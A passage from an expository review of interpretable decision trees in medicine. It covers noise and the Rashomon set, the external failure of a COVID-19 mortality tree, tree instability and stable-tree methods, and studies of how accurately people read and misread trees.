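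A large Rashomon set gives people a choice among trees, but all of them may be inaccurate, because the tolerance is measured from the best tree. If a boosted model is far more accurate than the best tree, it is also far more accurate than nearly all the other trees in the set.

### Why noisy outcomes favor simple models

Outcomes are noisy when they depend partly on things the data don't include. A patient with excellent readings may die of an infection caught a week later. This noise narrows the gap in accuracy between simple and complex models.

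Suppose a black box mislabels 5% of patients and a small tree 10%. Now let chance reverse the outcome for 20% of patients. A model is then wrong about a patient if it was right before and the outcome changed, or wrong before and the outcome stayed the same. For an original error rate of e, the new rate is 0.2 × (1 − e) + 0.8 × e, or 0.2 + 0.6e:

| Outcomes reversed by chance | Black box | Tree |
|---|---|---|
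| None | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 23% | 26% |
| 40% | 41% | 42% |

Without noise, the tree makes twice as many errors as the black box. With 40% of outcomes reversed, it makes about 2% more, which is within a 5% tolerance. Noise also makes learning harder. A flexible program has more ways to fit chance patterns, so its developers have to restrain it, and it loses some of its advantage. When many models perform almost equally well for these reasons, one of them is more likely to be simple.

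The argument has two weaknesses. First, some of what looks like noise is missing information, and a new blood test or a better scan might again make a complex model more accurate than a simple one. Second, whether a tree is "nearly as good" depends on the score. Of the later heart-attack patients in Ontario, 10.5% died. If the best model mislabeled 10% of them, a "tree" that asked no questions and labeled everyone a survivor would mislabel 10.5%, exactly at the limit of a 5% tolerance, yet it would be useless because it treats every patient the same. Deaths within 30 days are certainly noisy, but the Ontario tree still ranked patients much worse than regression did. For rare outcomes, the Rashomon set is informative only if the score gives missed deaths extra weight or measures how well the model ranks patients.

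### Images, text and long records

All these comparisons use tables, in which each column has a fixed meaning. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues left out tasks that require a model to work directly on images, sequences or changes over time. In a chest X-ray, a tree could only test conditions such as whether pixel 40,213 is brighter than 0.6, and that pixel shows a different part of the body if the patient moves slightly. In a doctor's notes, testing for the word "pneumonia" would not distinguish a diagnosis from "no sign of pneumonia".

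Long records raise a similar problem. Ten days of hourly pulse readings are 240 numbers, and a trend may matter more than any one of them. Someone has to decide in advance which summaries to give the tree, such as the lowest reading or the change since yesterday, and the tree can't use anything they omit.

A hospital can use a neural network to turn a scan into a few findings for a tree to use, but nobody can follow how the network produced them. A radiologist can instead record the findings by hand, which keeps every step understandable but takes time, and two radiologists may disagree.

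### What a small loss means for 100,000 patients

To picture a difference in AUC, consider 100,000 heart-attack patients with Ontario's death rate of 10.5%. Without extra care, 10,500 of them would die within 30 days. Suppose hospitals can give extra care to the 20,000 with the highest predicted risk, and that this care prevents one in ten deaths among them. The AUCs in the table come from Ontario. The other figures are rough because they assume that each model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who die and one for patients who survive.

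| Model | AUC | Deaths expected among the 20,000 | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.858 | 7,090 | 709 |
| Logistic regression | 0.852 | 6,970 | 697 |
| GRACE score | 0.826 | 6,470 | 647 |
| Single tree | 0.767 | 5,450 | 545 |

Choosing the tree instead of the best model would lead to 164 more deaths. Even the 0.006 gap between the two regression models, which many researchers would ignore, would lead to 12 more deaths.

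The calculation assumes that staff use every model equally often. If they used the tree for all patients, the best regression model would save more lives only if they used it for at least 77% of them (545 ÷ 709). In a clinic without electronic records, a tree on a card might save more lives.

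## Does a tree still work on new patients and new data?

A tree can predict well for the patients it was built on and fail at another hospital. A well-documented example comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Li Yan and colleagues studied blood samples from 485 infected patients in the Wuhan region of China. They reported in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (2020) that three routine blood tests could predict death more than 10 days ahead with over 90% accuracy. The tests measure lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that rises when tissue breaks down; C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation; and the share of white blood cells that are lymphocytes.

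Trisotech's *Decision Modeler Report*, a software company's page, sets out the tree from the team's preprint, with the death rate in each leaf:

| LDH | CRP | Lymphocytes | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 U/L or above | Not used | Not used | 98% |
| Below 365 U/L | Below 41.2 mg/L | Not used | 0% |
| Below 365 U/L | 41.2 mg/L or above | Above 14.7% | 25% |
| Below 365 U/L | 41.2 mg/L or above | 14.7% or below | 85% |

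A patient with an LDH of 400 reaches the first leaf after one question, and a doctor who took the table literally would expect that patient to die.

### Blood taken too late

The tree was built mainly from each patient's last blood sample, according to Chang, Jia and colleagues (2023) in *Validation and refinement of two interpretable models for coronavirus disease 2019 prognosis*. Doctors take that sample shortly before the patient dies or goes home, when a dying patient's tissue is breaking down and a recovering patient's results are close to normal. It is much easier to tell the two groups apart then than on the day of admission, when the hospital has to decide who needs the most care.

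Chang and colleagues measured the difference on 944 patients from three hospitals in Wuhan, 79 of whom died:

| Sample used | Deaths caught | Survivors labeled "death" | "Death" labels that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 73 of 79 | 44 | 62% | 94.7% |
| First | 69 of 79 | 145 | 32% | 83.6% |

Predicting that everyone would survive would have been correct for 91.6% of these patients, so on first samples the tree was less accurate than that simple rule. The tree still identified most of the patients who died, whom the simple rule would have missed.

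The mix of patients also matters, because the same tree's "death" labels are less often right where fewer patients die. About 46% of the patients in the original data died, compared with 8% here. Suppose a tree catches 90% of deaths and wrongly labels 15% of survivors. Among 1,000 patients of whom 460 die, it gives the label "death" to 414 who die and 81 who survive, so 84% of those labels are right. Among 1,000 of whom 84 die, it gives that label to about 76 who die and 137 who survive, so only 36% are right.

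### One tree out of a thousand

The published tree also depended on chance. Its designers built it from a single random draw of 70% of the 351 training patients with complete results. *Model stability of COVID-19 mortality prediction with biomarkers* (2020), a preprint from Eindhoven University of Technology, repeated that draw 1,000 times, building a tree each time with the same three tests and the same method. The researchers tested each tree on the 110 patients the designers had set aside, 13 of whom died.

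The trees caught 86% of the deaths on average, with a range of 62% to 100%. Of the patients they predicted would die, between 52% and 81% did. For blood taken one day before the outcome, the original paper had reported a perfect score, but the repeated trees missed 14% of deaths on average and up to 33%. The researchers concluded that the evidence for accurate warnings around 10 days ahead was not solid.

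Part of this spread comes from the small test group. It had only 13 deaths, so each one changes the measured sensitivity by almost 8 percentage points. Even a tree that caught all 13 could have a true sensitivity as low as 75%.

### Patients in other countries

*Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19 Using Publicly Available Data* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) compared the tree with a model that used only age. The Dutch records came from *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19* (Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues). The French patients were in intensive care.

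| Patients | Deaths caught | Survivors labeled "death" | AUC of the tree | AUC of age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 144 of 154 | 38 of 190 (20%) | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| Netherlands | 53 of 61 | 147 of 244 (60%) | 0.633 | 0.775 |
| France | 39 of 42 | 61 of 74 (82%) | 0.552 | 0.645 |

The counts in the table are reconstructions. For the Dutch patients, Chatterjee and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.924 and a specificity of 0.265 for the tree, but these figures are the shares of its "survive" and "death" predictions that were correct. The figures match both the number of deaths and the AUC only when read this way, and the same is true for the other two groups.

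The tree did clearly worse than age alone in the Netherlands. The gap in France and the tree's small lead in Wuhan could both be due to chance. Comparing AUCs slightly favors age, because the tree gives only two labels while age can rank patients year by year. But this does not affect the tree's false alarms. In the Netherlands, the tree classified 49% of patients correctly, while labeling everyone a survivor would have been correct for 80%.

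The LDH results suggest why. The median LDH among survivors was 251 in Wuhan, 314 in the Netherlands and 389 in France. More than half of the French survivors were therefore above the cut-off of 365, and the tree predicted death for them at its first question.

Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues (2022), in *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients*, tested the tree on 120 patients in India and found it 88% accurate for death and 65% accurate for severe illness. The 88% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the 120 died. The tree was not built to predict severe illness, although hospitals need that prediction to plan beds.

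The tree's designers replied to their critics in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had also published the tree. Their reply has the same title as the critique it answered, *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021). It is fair to judge the tree by the use Yan and colleagues had proposed, which was to identify the highest-risk patients quickly so that hospitals could treat them first. That requires an early blood sample, and on first samples in Wuhan the tree gave about two false alarms for every death it correctly predicted.

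### Easy to test, and perhaps easy to believe

Critics could test the tree quickly because it was simple enough for anyone with three blood results per patient to apply without software or help from the designers. The designers had also put their code and test data online in the repository *Pre Surv COVID 19*. The Eindhoven researchers downloaded the data in May 2020 and posted their re-analysis at the end of July.

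The same simplicity may have made the tree easier to believe. Yan and colleagues pointed out that its main split agrees with medical knowledge, since LDH rises with tissue damage in diseases such as pneumonia. Patients who died did have higher LDH in Wuhan, the Netherlands and France, so a doctor reading the tree would have found sensible tests with splits in the right direction. The errors were in the cut-offs and the leaf probabilities, and nobody can tell by reading a tree whether a cut-off of 365 should have been 450. Reading is better at exposing a split in the wrong direction, like the one on asthma in the pneumonia example. None of these studies measured whether doctors trusted the tree more because they could read it, so that effect remains a guess.

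### Repairing a tree that has failed

The obvious solution is to learn a new tree from local patients. Chang and colleagues did this with half of their 944 patients and tested the result on the other half. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 93.2%, which they present as a great improvement. But the new tree, which used LDH and urea, correctly predicted only 20 of the 40 deaths in the test half, while the old one predicted 35. Its AUC was also lower, at 0.85 against 0.89. The new tree was more accurate mainly because it predicted death less often.

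Fitting a new model to the same blood tests does not always work either. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a new model that combined them with age and sex. Its AUC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it, but 0.60 in one of the two groups used to check it.

An easier repair is to keep the tree's questions and replace its leaf probabilities. Of the 200 Dutch patients whom the tree labeled "death", 53 died (27%), compared with 8 of the 105 whom it labeled "survive" (8%). A Dutch hospital could have printed those two risks on the card. The risks would then have matched these patients' outcomes, but the tree would not have been very useful, because two thirds of the patients were in the higher-risk group.

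### How one patient can change a whole tree

The 1,000 COVID-19 trees differed even though they were all built from data on the same 351 people. This instability is a general weakness of decision trees and arises when two questions are almost equally good.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients died, and a program is choosing between two first questions. Now replace one patient who died with low blood pressure and healthy kidneys by one who died with normal blood pressure and poor kidney function:

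| | Low blood pressure? | Poor kidney function? |
|---|---|---|
| Before: deaths among "yes" | 30 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Before: deaths among "no" | 10 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Before: drop in Gini impurity | **0.080** | 0.065 |
| After: deaths among "yes" | 29 of 49 | 30 of 51 |
| After: deaths among "no" | 11 of 51 | 10 of 49 |
| After: drop in Gini impurity | 0.071 | **0.074** |

Changing one record out of 100 has changed the first question. The program now divides the patients into different groups, so it chooses every later question using different data. For example, the old first question put a woman with low blood pressure and healthy kidneys in a group where 60% died, and the new one puts her in a group where 20% died, although her readings are the same. Later questions may or may not correct this.

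The two trees may be equally accurate overall, which would put them in the same Rashomon set. The choice between them still matters to the woman and to a doctor who has learned to use the first tree. A researcher who saw only the second tree might report that kidney function matters most, even though a single patient's data determined the order of the splits.

### Choosing a stable tree

A forest is more stable than a single tree but too complex for a person to follow. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) look instead for a single tree that would change little when retrained on new data, for example when a hospital starts with few records and collects more over time.

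The first step is to measure how different two trees are. The method treats each tree as a set of routes, and describes each route by the range it allows for every variable and the label at its end. The distance between two routes grows as their ranges diverge. If ages run from 20 to 100 and a cut-off moves from 60 to 64, each route with a limit at that cut-off changes by 4 ÷ (2 × 80) = 0.025. A different label adds much more, for example 8 for trees of depth four. The distance between the trees is the smallest total that any pairing of their routes gives. Trees that differ only in the order of their questions count as identical.

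Their method uses this measure to pick a tree:

1. Set aside part of the training data, and build many trees from random draws of the rest, with various limits on depth and leaf size.
2. Build a second collection in the same way from all the training data.
3. For each tree in the second collection, calculate its average distance from the trees in the first, and its AUC on patients not used to build it.
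4. Discard every tree that another tree beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
5. Choose among the remaining trees according to how much accuracy the users would give up for stability.

The fourth step left about five trees on average. One of the six medical examples concerns 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. With ordinary cross-validation, the tree built on half of the training data had a depth of four and used five variables, but the tree retrained on all of the data had a depth of two and used two variables. With the new method, both trees used the same variables, and one cut-off moved by about 7% of its range.

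Across the six examples, the most stable tree was 38% closer to the first collection than the most accurate tree was. Its average AUC was 0.763 against 0.800, a loss of 4.6% relative to the best tree in the collection. Compared with ordinary cross-validated CART, which is what a hospital would normally get, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC in three of the six examples, so the loss in practice may be close to zero. The stable trees still had about 44 nodes on average, too many to fit on a card.

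The distance measure also ignores how many patients a change in cut-off affects, so moving an age cut-off from 60 to 64 counts the same whether 5 or 500 patients are in that range. A stable tree can also be wrong. If every sample of Wuhan patients had produced a cut-off near 365, the COVID-19 tree would have passed this test and still failed on patients in France.

### Leaves with too few events

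Small datasets make trees even less stable, because each leaf's probability depends on a handful of people. For models such as logistic regression, researchers often check the number of events per variable, which is the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number of variables considered. A common minimum is 10, and a newer recommendation is 20.

Zhang, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, reviewed 13 reports, one of which was devoted to decision trees. That report used records of 537 patients in a neurological intensive care unit, only 21 of whom had an infection. With 16 candidate variables, there were 1.3 infections per variable. The two trees had AUCs of 0.852 and 0.920, both measured on the patients used to build them. The highest-risk group had five infections.

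If those five infections had occurred among 25 patients, the leaf would show a risk of 20%, but the true risk could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%, and a nurse reading the leaf would not see that range.

Zhang and colleagues say that the thresholds of 10 and 20 do not apply to trees. They judge a tree by its total number of events, its depth and the stability of its leaves. A tree probably needs more data than the usual count suggests. A basic regression estimates one weight for each of 16 variables, while a tree may choose among hundreds of cut-offs for each variable, and may do so again in every subgroup.

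With enough data, a single tree can do well. The largest study in the review covered 122,386 periods of catheter use in Taiwan, with 10,676 infections for training. Its single tree and a random forest both had an AUC of 0.788 on the development data.

The small tree had another flaw, also found in the COVID-19 tree. It was meant to predict infection at admission, but the first question in one version was how long the patient had a catheter, which nobody knows at admission. Patients who stay longer have more time to become infected, so the answer partly reveals the outcome. Ten of the 12 reports on models for use at admission or when the catheter goes in had this flaw. A reader can spot it more easily in a tree than in most models because the question is printed at the top.

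### Stress tests before new patients arrive

Testing a rule on new patients is slow and expensive, so Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, asked whether developers could find weak rules beforehand. They studied PECARN's rule for abdominal injuries, which is separate from the head-injury rules. It uses seven questions to identify children who are very unlikely to need urgent treatment for an injury inside the abdomen. The data covered 12,044 children, 203 of whom needed such treatment.

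The researchers used two thirds of the children to build alternative rules with several methods, and checked them on the other third, which included 70 injured children:

| Rule | Sensitivity on the first two thirds | Sensitivity on the other third | Specificity on the other third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PECARN rule | 98% | 94% | 41% |
| RuleFit (a set of weighted rules) | 95% | 97% | 33% |
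| CART rule list | 94% | 91% | 28% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% | 90% | 58% |
| CART tree | 95% | 84% | 56% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% | 71% | 68% |

The ordinary tree lost 11 percentage points and the forest-based rule lost 27, so both had fitted chance patterns in the first group. The comparison is biased toward the original rule, because PECARN built it using data from all the children, including the last third.

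Kornblith and colleagues also found that the different methods kept using three variables: signs of injury on the abdominal wall, such as a seat-belt mark; a coma score below 14; and a tender abdomen. They then tested the original rule on 2,188 children from 14 other trauma centers. It caught 60 of the 62 injured children, and the three variables alone caught the same 60.

Dropping the other four questions would have missed 11 more injured children in the PECARN data, which the researchers considered unacceptable. Those questions showed no benefit in the outside group, but with only 62 injured children there, that is weak evidence that they are useless. The rules ranked in the same order in the stress test as they did in the outside children, so checks that take minutes on a laptop could save a hospital from testing a rule that is likely to fail. The researchers, who included two designers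 of the original rule, still want a new study of future patients before anyone uses it.

### What the standards ask of a tree

Two sets of standards address these problems. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what a paper about a prediction model should report. PROBAST is a tool for judging how likely a study's results are to be biased, and PROBAST+AI, a 2025 update, extends it to machine learning. Zhang and colleagues used the original PROBAST, which has four parts, and rated the urinary-infection tree at high risk of bias in all of them. The table sets their main objections beside the matching facts about the COVID-19 tree:

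| Part of PROBAST | Urinary-infection tree | COVID-19 tree |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 537 patients from one unit | Almost half the patients died |
| Predictors | Time with a catheter, unknown at admission | Blood taken shortly before death or discharge |
| Outcome | A positive urine culture, without the symptoms that the full definition requires | Death, which leaves little room for dispute |
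| Analysis | 21 infections and no test on other patients | 13 deaths in the test group, and a final tree from one random draw |

A readable tree needs these checks as much as a black-box model does. All 13 reports in the review were at high risk of bias overall, and only two tested a model on patients from another place or time.

Zhang and colleagues mark studies down for cutting measurements such as age into two groups, a common criticism. By one estimate, this loses about 37% of the statistical power when the risk rises steadily with the measurement. A tree always cuts measurements this way, so its developers can avoid the problem only by choosing another kind of model. They can still follow the reviewers' other advice and confirm on independent patients any cut-off that a program found in the data, which for a learned tree means every cut-off.

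Developers can also print the number of patients and events in each leaf. Trisotech's table for the COVID-19 tree gives a death rate of 0% in one leaf without saying how many patients were in it. No deaths among 300 patients would be strong evidence of a low risk, but with only 30 patients the true risk could be about 10%.

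## Can people read a tree correctly?

A tree that stays accurate on new patients still fails if the person using it reaches the wrong leaf, or reaches the right leaf but misunderstands why. Researchers have mostly studied the first problem, by giving people a tree and a case and checking their answers.

### Following a case to its leaf

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, paid 1,000 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific to work by hand through a decision tree, a logistic regression model, and a small neural network with one hidden layer of three units. Each person first worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for a set of inputs. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would be right about half the time.

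The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

| Answered correctly | Tree | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" one input changes | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both questions | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree was clearly the easiest of the three, yet almost a quarter of these people got the first question about it wrong. Of the 213 people who missed it, 125 (59%) got the second tree question right, which is not much better than guessing. Most of the errors on the first question were therefore probably not careless slips, and many of these people may never have understood how to follow a tree.

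The comparison with regression somewhat favors the tree. To use the regression model, people had to multiply decimals on a worksheet and then calculate a power. A clinic would more likely use a points score that adds whole numbers, which Slack and colleagues did not test. Some people needed more than 30 minutes for the neural network, even though it was far smaller than any in practical use.

Longer routes through a tree led to more mistakes. Slack and colleagues counted the elementary steps a computer takes to run each model. A tree takes three steps per question plus two at the leaf, so a route with five questions takes 17 steps and one with ten takes 32. As the count rose, people's accuracy on trees fell clearly, while the other two models showed no clear trend. The researchers did not limit the depth of their trees, so some routes were longer than a designer would print on a card.

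### Short routes matter more than small trees

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested much more experienced readers. Their 69 respondents were computing researchers, faculty and students in Slovenia and Croatia. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammal, fish and reptile. The survey had 98 questions, but 17 people, 15 of them students, stopped after the first task.

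| Task | All respondents correct | Data-mining experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 99% | About 97% |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | Same as students | Same as experts |
| Say which features would have to change for a different class | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Find an unusual feature of a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

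To find an unusual feature, a reader has to scan the whole tree for a small leaf that lies apart from the main one for that class, much as a doctor would when looking for a strange branch in a medical tree. Respondents found this task the hardest. More than a third of the students' answers were wrong, although they had all taken a data mining course and the trees were small. Yet one of the main arguments for trees is that people can spot such oddities, as the physicians did with the diabetes tree.

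The researchers then varied one property of the trees at a time. The depth of the leaf containing the answer mattered most. When people classified an animal, a deeper leaf made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the question significantly harder in 16. The number of leaves mattered less, and hardly at all when the answer was near the top. Depth had little measurable effect on accuracy, perhaps because the trees were small and the participants were good at reading them.

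If most patients need only one or two questions, staff will find the tree quick to use even if a few rare cases need six. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases and the most important information near the top.

They also found that negative statements slowed readers down and led to more mistakes, with a larger effect than extra depth or extra leaves. They tested statements that people checked against a tree, but the same may be true of the questions in the tree itself. One question in the heart-attack tree is whether the blood pressure stayed above 91 throughout, so the dangerous answer is "no". The wording "Did the pressure ever fall to 91 or below?" divides the patients the same way and is probably safer to print.

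The error rate for the basic task of following a tree was 23% in the study by Slack and colleagues and 2.4% in the one by Piltaver and colleagues. Slack and colleagues used inputs with names such as "a" and "b" and values such as −80. Piltaver and colleagues used familiar animals, required everyone to answer a practice question correctly before starting, and had readers with far more training.

The difference matters because misreading a tree makes its predictions less accurate in use. Suppose a tree with two labels is right for 80% of patients, and misreadings are equally common whether the tree is right or wrong. A reader who misreads it 2.4% of the time gets the right label for 0.8 × 0.976 + 0.2 × 0.024, or 78.6% of patients. With an error rate of 23%, the figure is 66.2%. An app that asks one question at a time, like the one for emergency surgery, removes this source of error, though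 its users no longer see the whole tree.

### Rules, tables and trees kept in memory

Similar experiments with other readable models help show what slows people down. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied sets of if-then rules, which people can check in any order. The study recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

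Longer rule sets added around 10 seconds to an answer, and newly defined terms added up to about 20 seconds. None of the changes in complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy first, so any difficulty probably led to slower answers. They also excluded everyone who failed a short practice test, which left 367 of the 900. The results therefore come from people who could already handle simple logic.

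The difficulty of new terms matters for medical trees because many of their questions contain one. "Altered mental status" in the PECARN head-injury rules covers several signs, and "severe type of accident" includes a height limit that depends on the child's age. An emergency doctor knows these definitions by heart, but a new nurse may have to look them up.

A tree can also be printed in another form without changing any prediction. A decision table gives each possible route its own column, so exactly one column fits any patient. This is the heart-attack tree as a table:

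| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 91 throughout? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Older than 62.5? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sinus tachycardia? | – | – | No | Yes |
| **Risk** | High | Low | Low | High |

Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility...*, compared tables like this with binary trees and two kinds of rules. People who used tables were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and most preferred them. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They had to classify cases, check statements, and judge whether two models were equivalent. Tables may have worked better because each question has a fixed row, while in a tree the same question can appear in several places.

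Lage and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), cite a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables in games. In 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models produced by three tree programs and three rule programs, and the students found the trees more understandable. Piltaver and colleagues report that the survey found more complex models less understandable, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show whether people read one format more accurately than another.

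Staff who use a tree every day may stop looking at the card and rely on memory. Chng's *Comparing Human Use of Fast & Frugal Tree with Machine-Learning Tree* had people learn a tree and then use it from memory to evaluate cars. One group learned a fast-and-frugal tree, and the other learned a tree built by C4.5, Ross Quinlan's tree-learning program. The preliminary results suggest that the fast-and-frugal tree was easier to use, even when both trees had the same number of questions. People who succeeded with the C4.5 tree tended to prune it in their heads until it resembled a fast-and-frugal one. If hospital staff do the same, they will be using a different tree from the one researchers tested, and its accuracy will be unknown.

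### Answers on the route that make no difference

Someone can follow every step correctly and still give the wrong reason for the result. Consider a tree with two questions:

1. Is the patient's blood pressure low? If so, the risk is high.
2. If not, is the patient's consciousness altered? If so, the risk is high; if not, it is low.

A confused man with normal blood pressure is at high risk. His route reads "blood pressure not low, consciousness altered, high risk", as if his normal blood pressure had contributed. The four possible patients show that it did not:

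| Blood pressure | Consciousness | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Altered | High risk |
| Low | Normal | High risk |
| Normal | Altered | High risk |
| Normal | Normal | Low risk |

Altered consciousness is enough for the label "high risk", whatever the blood pressure. This patient's route includes a normal blood pressure reading only because the tree tests blood pressure first. If it tested consciousness first, every patient would keep the same label, but the route for an alert patient with low blood pressure would make being alert look like a danger.

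The mistake could affect care. A nurse who believes the label depends on both answers might think it no longer applies once the man's blood pressure drops. Staff could also make the reverse error with a patient who has low blood pressure and altered consciousness. That patient leaves the tree at the first question, so the route includes only blood pressure. Staff might raise the pressure and expect the label to change, but it would stay the same.

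*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) defines an answer as redundant if the other answers on the route already guarantee the label. A reader can check this by hand, by confirming that every route to a different label conflicts with at least one of the remaining answers.

The woman of 70 in the heart-attack example had a blood pressure that stayed above 91 and a normal pulse. Those two facts guarantee the label "low risk", because her blood pressure rules out one of the two "high risk" leaves and her pulse rules out the other. Her age is therefore redundant, even though it is on her route. For an older patient with sinus tachycardia, the blood pressure is redundant, because a lower reading would also have led to "high risk". Two of the tree's four routes, or 50%, therefore contain a redundant answer. Izza and colleagues include this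 tree among 24 published examples and give the same figure.

The same problem can make a lender's explanation absurd. Anna's lender refused her loan because her repayments were too high for her income and she had been in her job for less than two years. Her route through the tree also includes "no missed payments". A letter that copied the route would list her clean payment record as a reason for refusing her.

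For some rules, however the questions are ordered, some paths through the tree include answers that aren't needed to justify the label. Suppose the label is "high risk" if any one of several signs is present. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" ends the process and a "no" leaves the same problem with one sign fewer. On the longest path to "high risk", a patient therefore answers "no" to every other question before the one "yes" that determines the label. Izza and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of signs and any program that learns the rule exactly.

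The PECARN head-injury rules have this form. If a child's only warning sign is a severe headache and that is the last question in the tree, the path contains six answers, only one of which explains the result. Printing the rule as a list headed "any of these" avoids this problem.

Izza and colleagues measured how common redundancy is by growing trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. In trees from a commercial program for optimal trees, limited to a depth of six, an average of 32.1% of the routes had at least one redundant answer. The average was 46.9% for the other program, ITI, which grows deeper trees. Searching for the smallest tree does not solve the problem. In four published trees from the optimal-tree programs OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the routes had a redundant answer, although each tree had only five to nine leaves.

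In deep trees, most of the answers along a path can be redundant. One path through a tree for thyroid disease had 40 questions, but five or six variables were enough to guarantee the label.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees in general are not interpretable if "interpretable" means having short explanations. This is too harsh on small trees, where the redundant part is often one answer in three and a careful reader can find it. They did not test readers, so their figures measure how often a route could mislead someone, not how often it does. Removing the redundant answers from a whole tree is also quick, taking an average of 0.06 seconds for the optimal trees and 0.29 seconds for the ITI trees. A hospital could have a program do this once and print the answers that matter next to each leaf.

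The shorter explanation is correct for labels but not necessarily for risks. Suppose 50% of patients with low blood pressure die, compared with 20% of patients with normal blood pressure and altered consciousness, and the tree labels both groups "high risk". The confused man gets this label whatever his blood pressure, but his normal blood pressure puts him in the leaf with the lower risk. A card that prints the risks should therefore include every condition on the path to the leaf.

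### What readers add to a tree

People can also draw conclusions that a model gives them no basis for. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 adults in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers built a tree and a logistic regression model from the same diabetes records. They showed 99 people four explanations of the tree and 101 people four explanations of the regression model:

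- the whole model, as a tree diagram or an equation with its weights;
- a chart of how important each measurement was overall;
- a map of how the prediction changed with two measurements;
- a sentence describing a change that would have led to a "low risk" prediction.

After each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, one statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. People could not infer this from the importance chart, because it showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

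When shown the whole model, only 50% of people correctly judged a statement that could be judged from it, and the share was almost the same for the tree as for the equation. The other explanations did better, with 53% for the sentence, 68% for the chart and 85% for the map. Far fewer people recognized when an explanation did not give enough information to judge a statement. The sentence did best here, but only 39% chose "cannot infer", and guessing among the three answers would give 33%. The share was significantly lower for the whole model than for the sentence.

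People who wrongly thought they could judge these statements were more confident than those who saw that they could not. Across the four explanations, people who worked with the tree were less likely to notice this than people who worked with the regression model. The results depend partly on wording, because each explanation had its own statements, and some sets may have been harder than others. Still, they are a reason not to rely on patients' own word that they understand a tree.

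Readers may assume that anything missing from a tree does not matter. The diabetes tree used three of the seven measurements and was 77% accurate, while the regression model used all seven and was 81% accurate, so the four the tree left out may well carry some information. A patient who sees that insulin is not in the tree could wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with diabetes.

Readers may also mistake a prediction for a cause. According to the sentence in the diabetes study, the model would have rated people "low risk" if they had a certain glucose level and body mass index. Someone could easily take this as a promise that losing enough weight to reach that index will prevent the disease. The model cannot support that conclusion because it only learned which measurements tend to go with diabetes. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as safer shows how wrong such a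 reading can be.

None of the experiments described here measured how often people make this mistake, and most of them could not have. For example, nobody who reads the animal tree thinks that a fish would become a mammal if it grew hair. But in medicine, asking what a tree would predict if a patient's blood pressure were lower sounds like advice to lower it.

### Would clinicians do better?

Most of the readers in these experiments were crowd workers, students or computer scientists, and many of the tasks involved invented data, aliens or animals. An emergency physician knows what the questions in the chest-pain tree mean, so they would probably read it faster and more accurately than a crowd worker reads a tree about "a" and "b". But a doctor who believes that older patients are at higher risk may be more likely to wrongly attribute the woman's label to her age. The volunteers could also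 concentrate on one question at a time, which doctors on a busy ward can rarely do.

The evidence on clinicians is much thinner. Two physicians who compared a tree with the French diabetes guideline noticed the gaps when researchers deliberately deleted rules. This did test their reading, but it was a very small test. The three physicians who discussed the diabetes tree from electronic records only gave their opinions of it, and the study that scored answers about trees of that kind used graduate students. *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) collected people's opinions of written explanations, not their answers to test questions.

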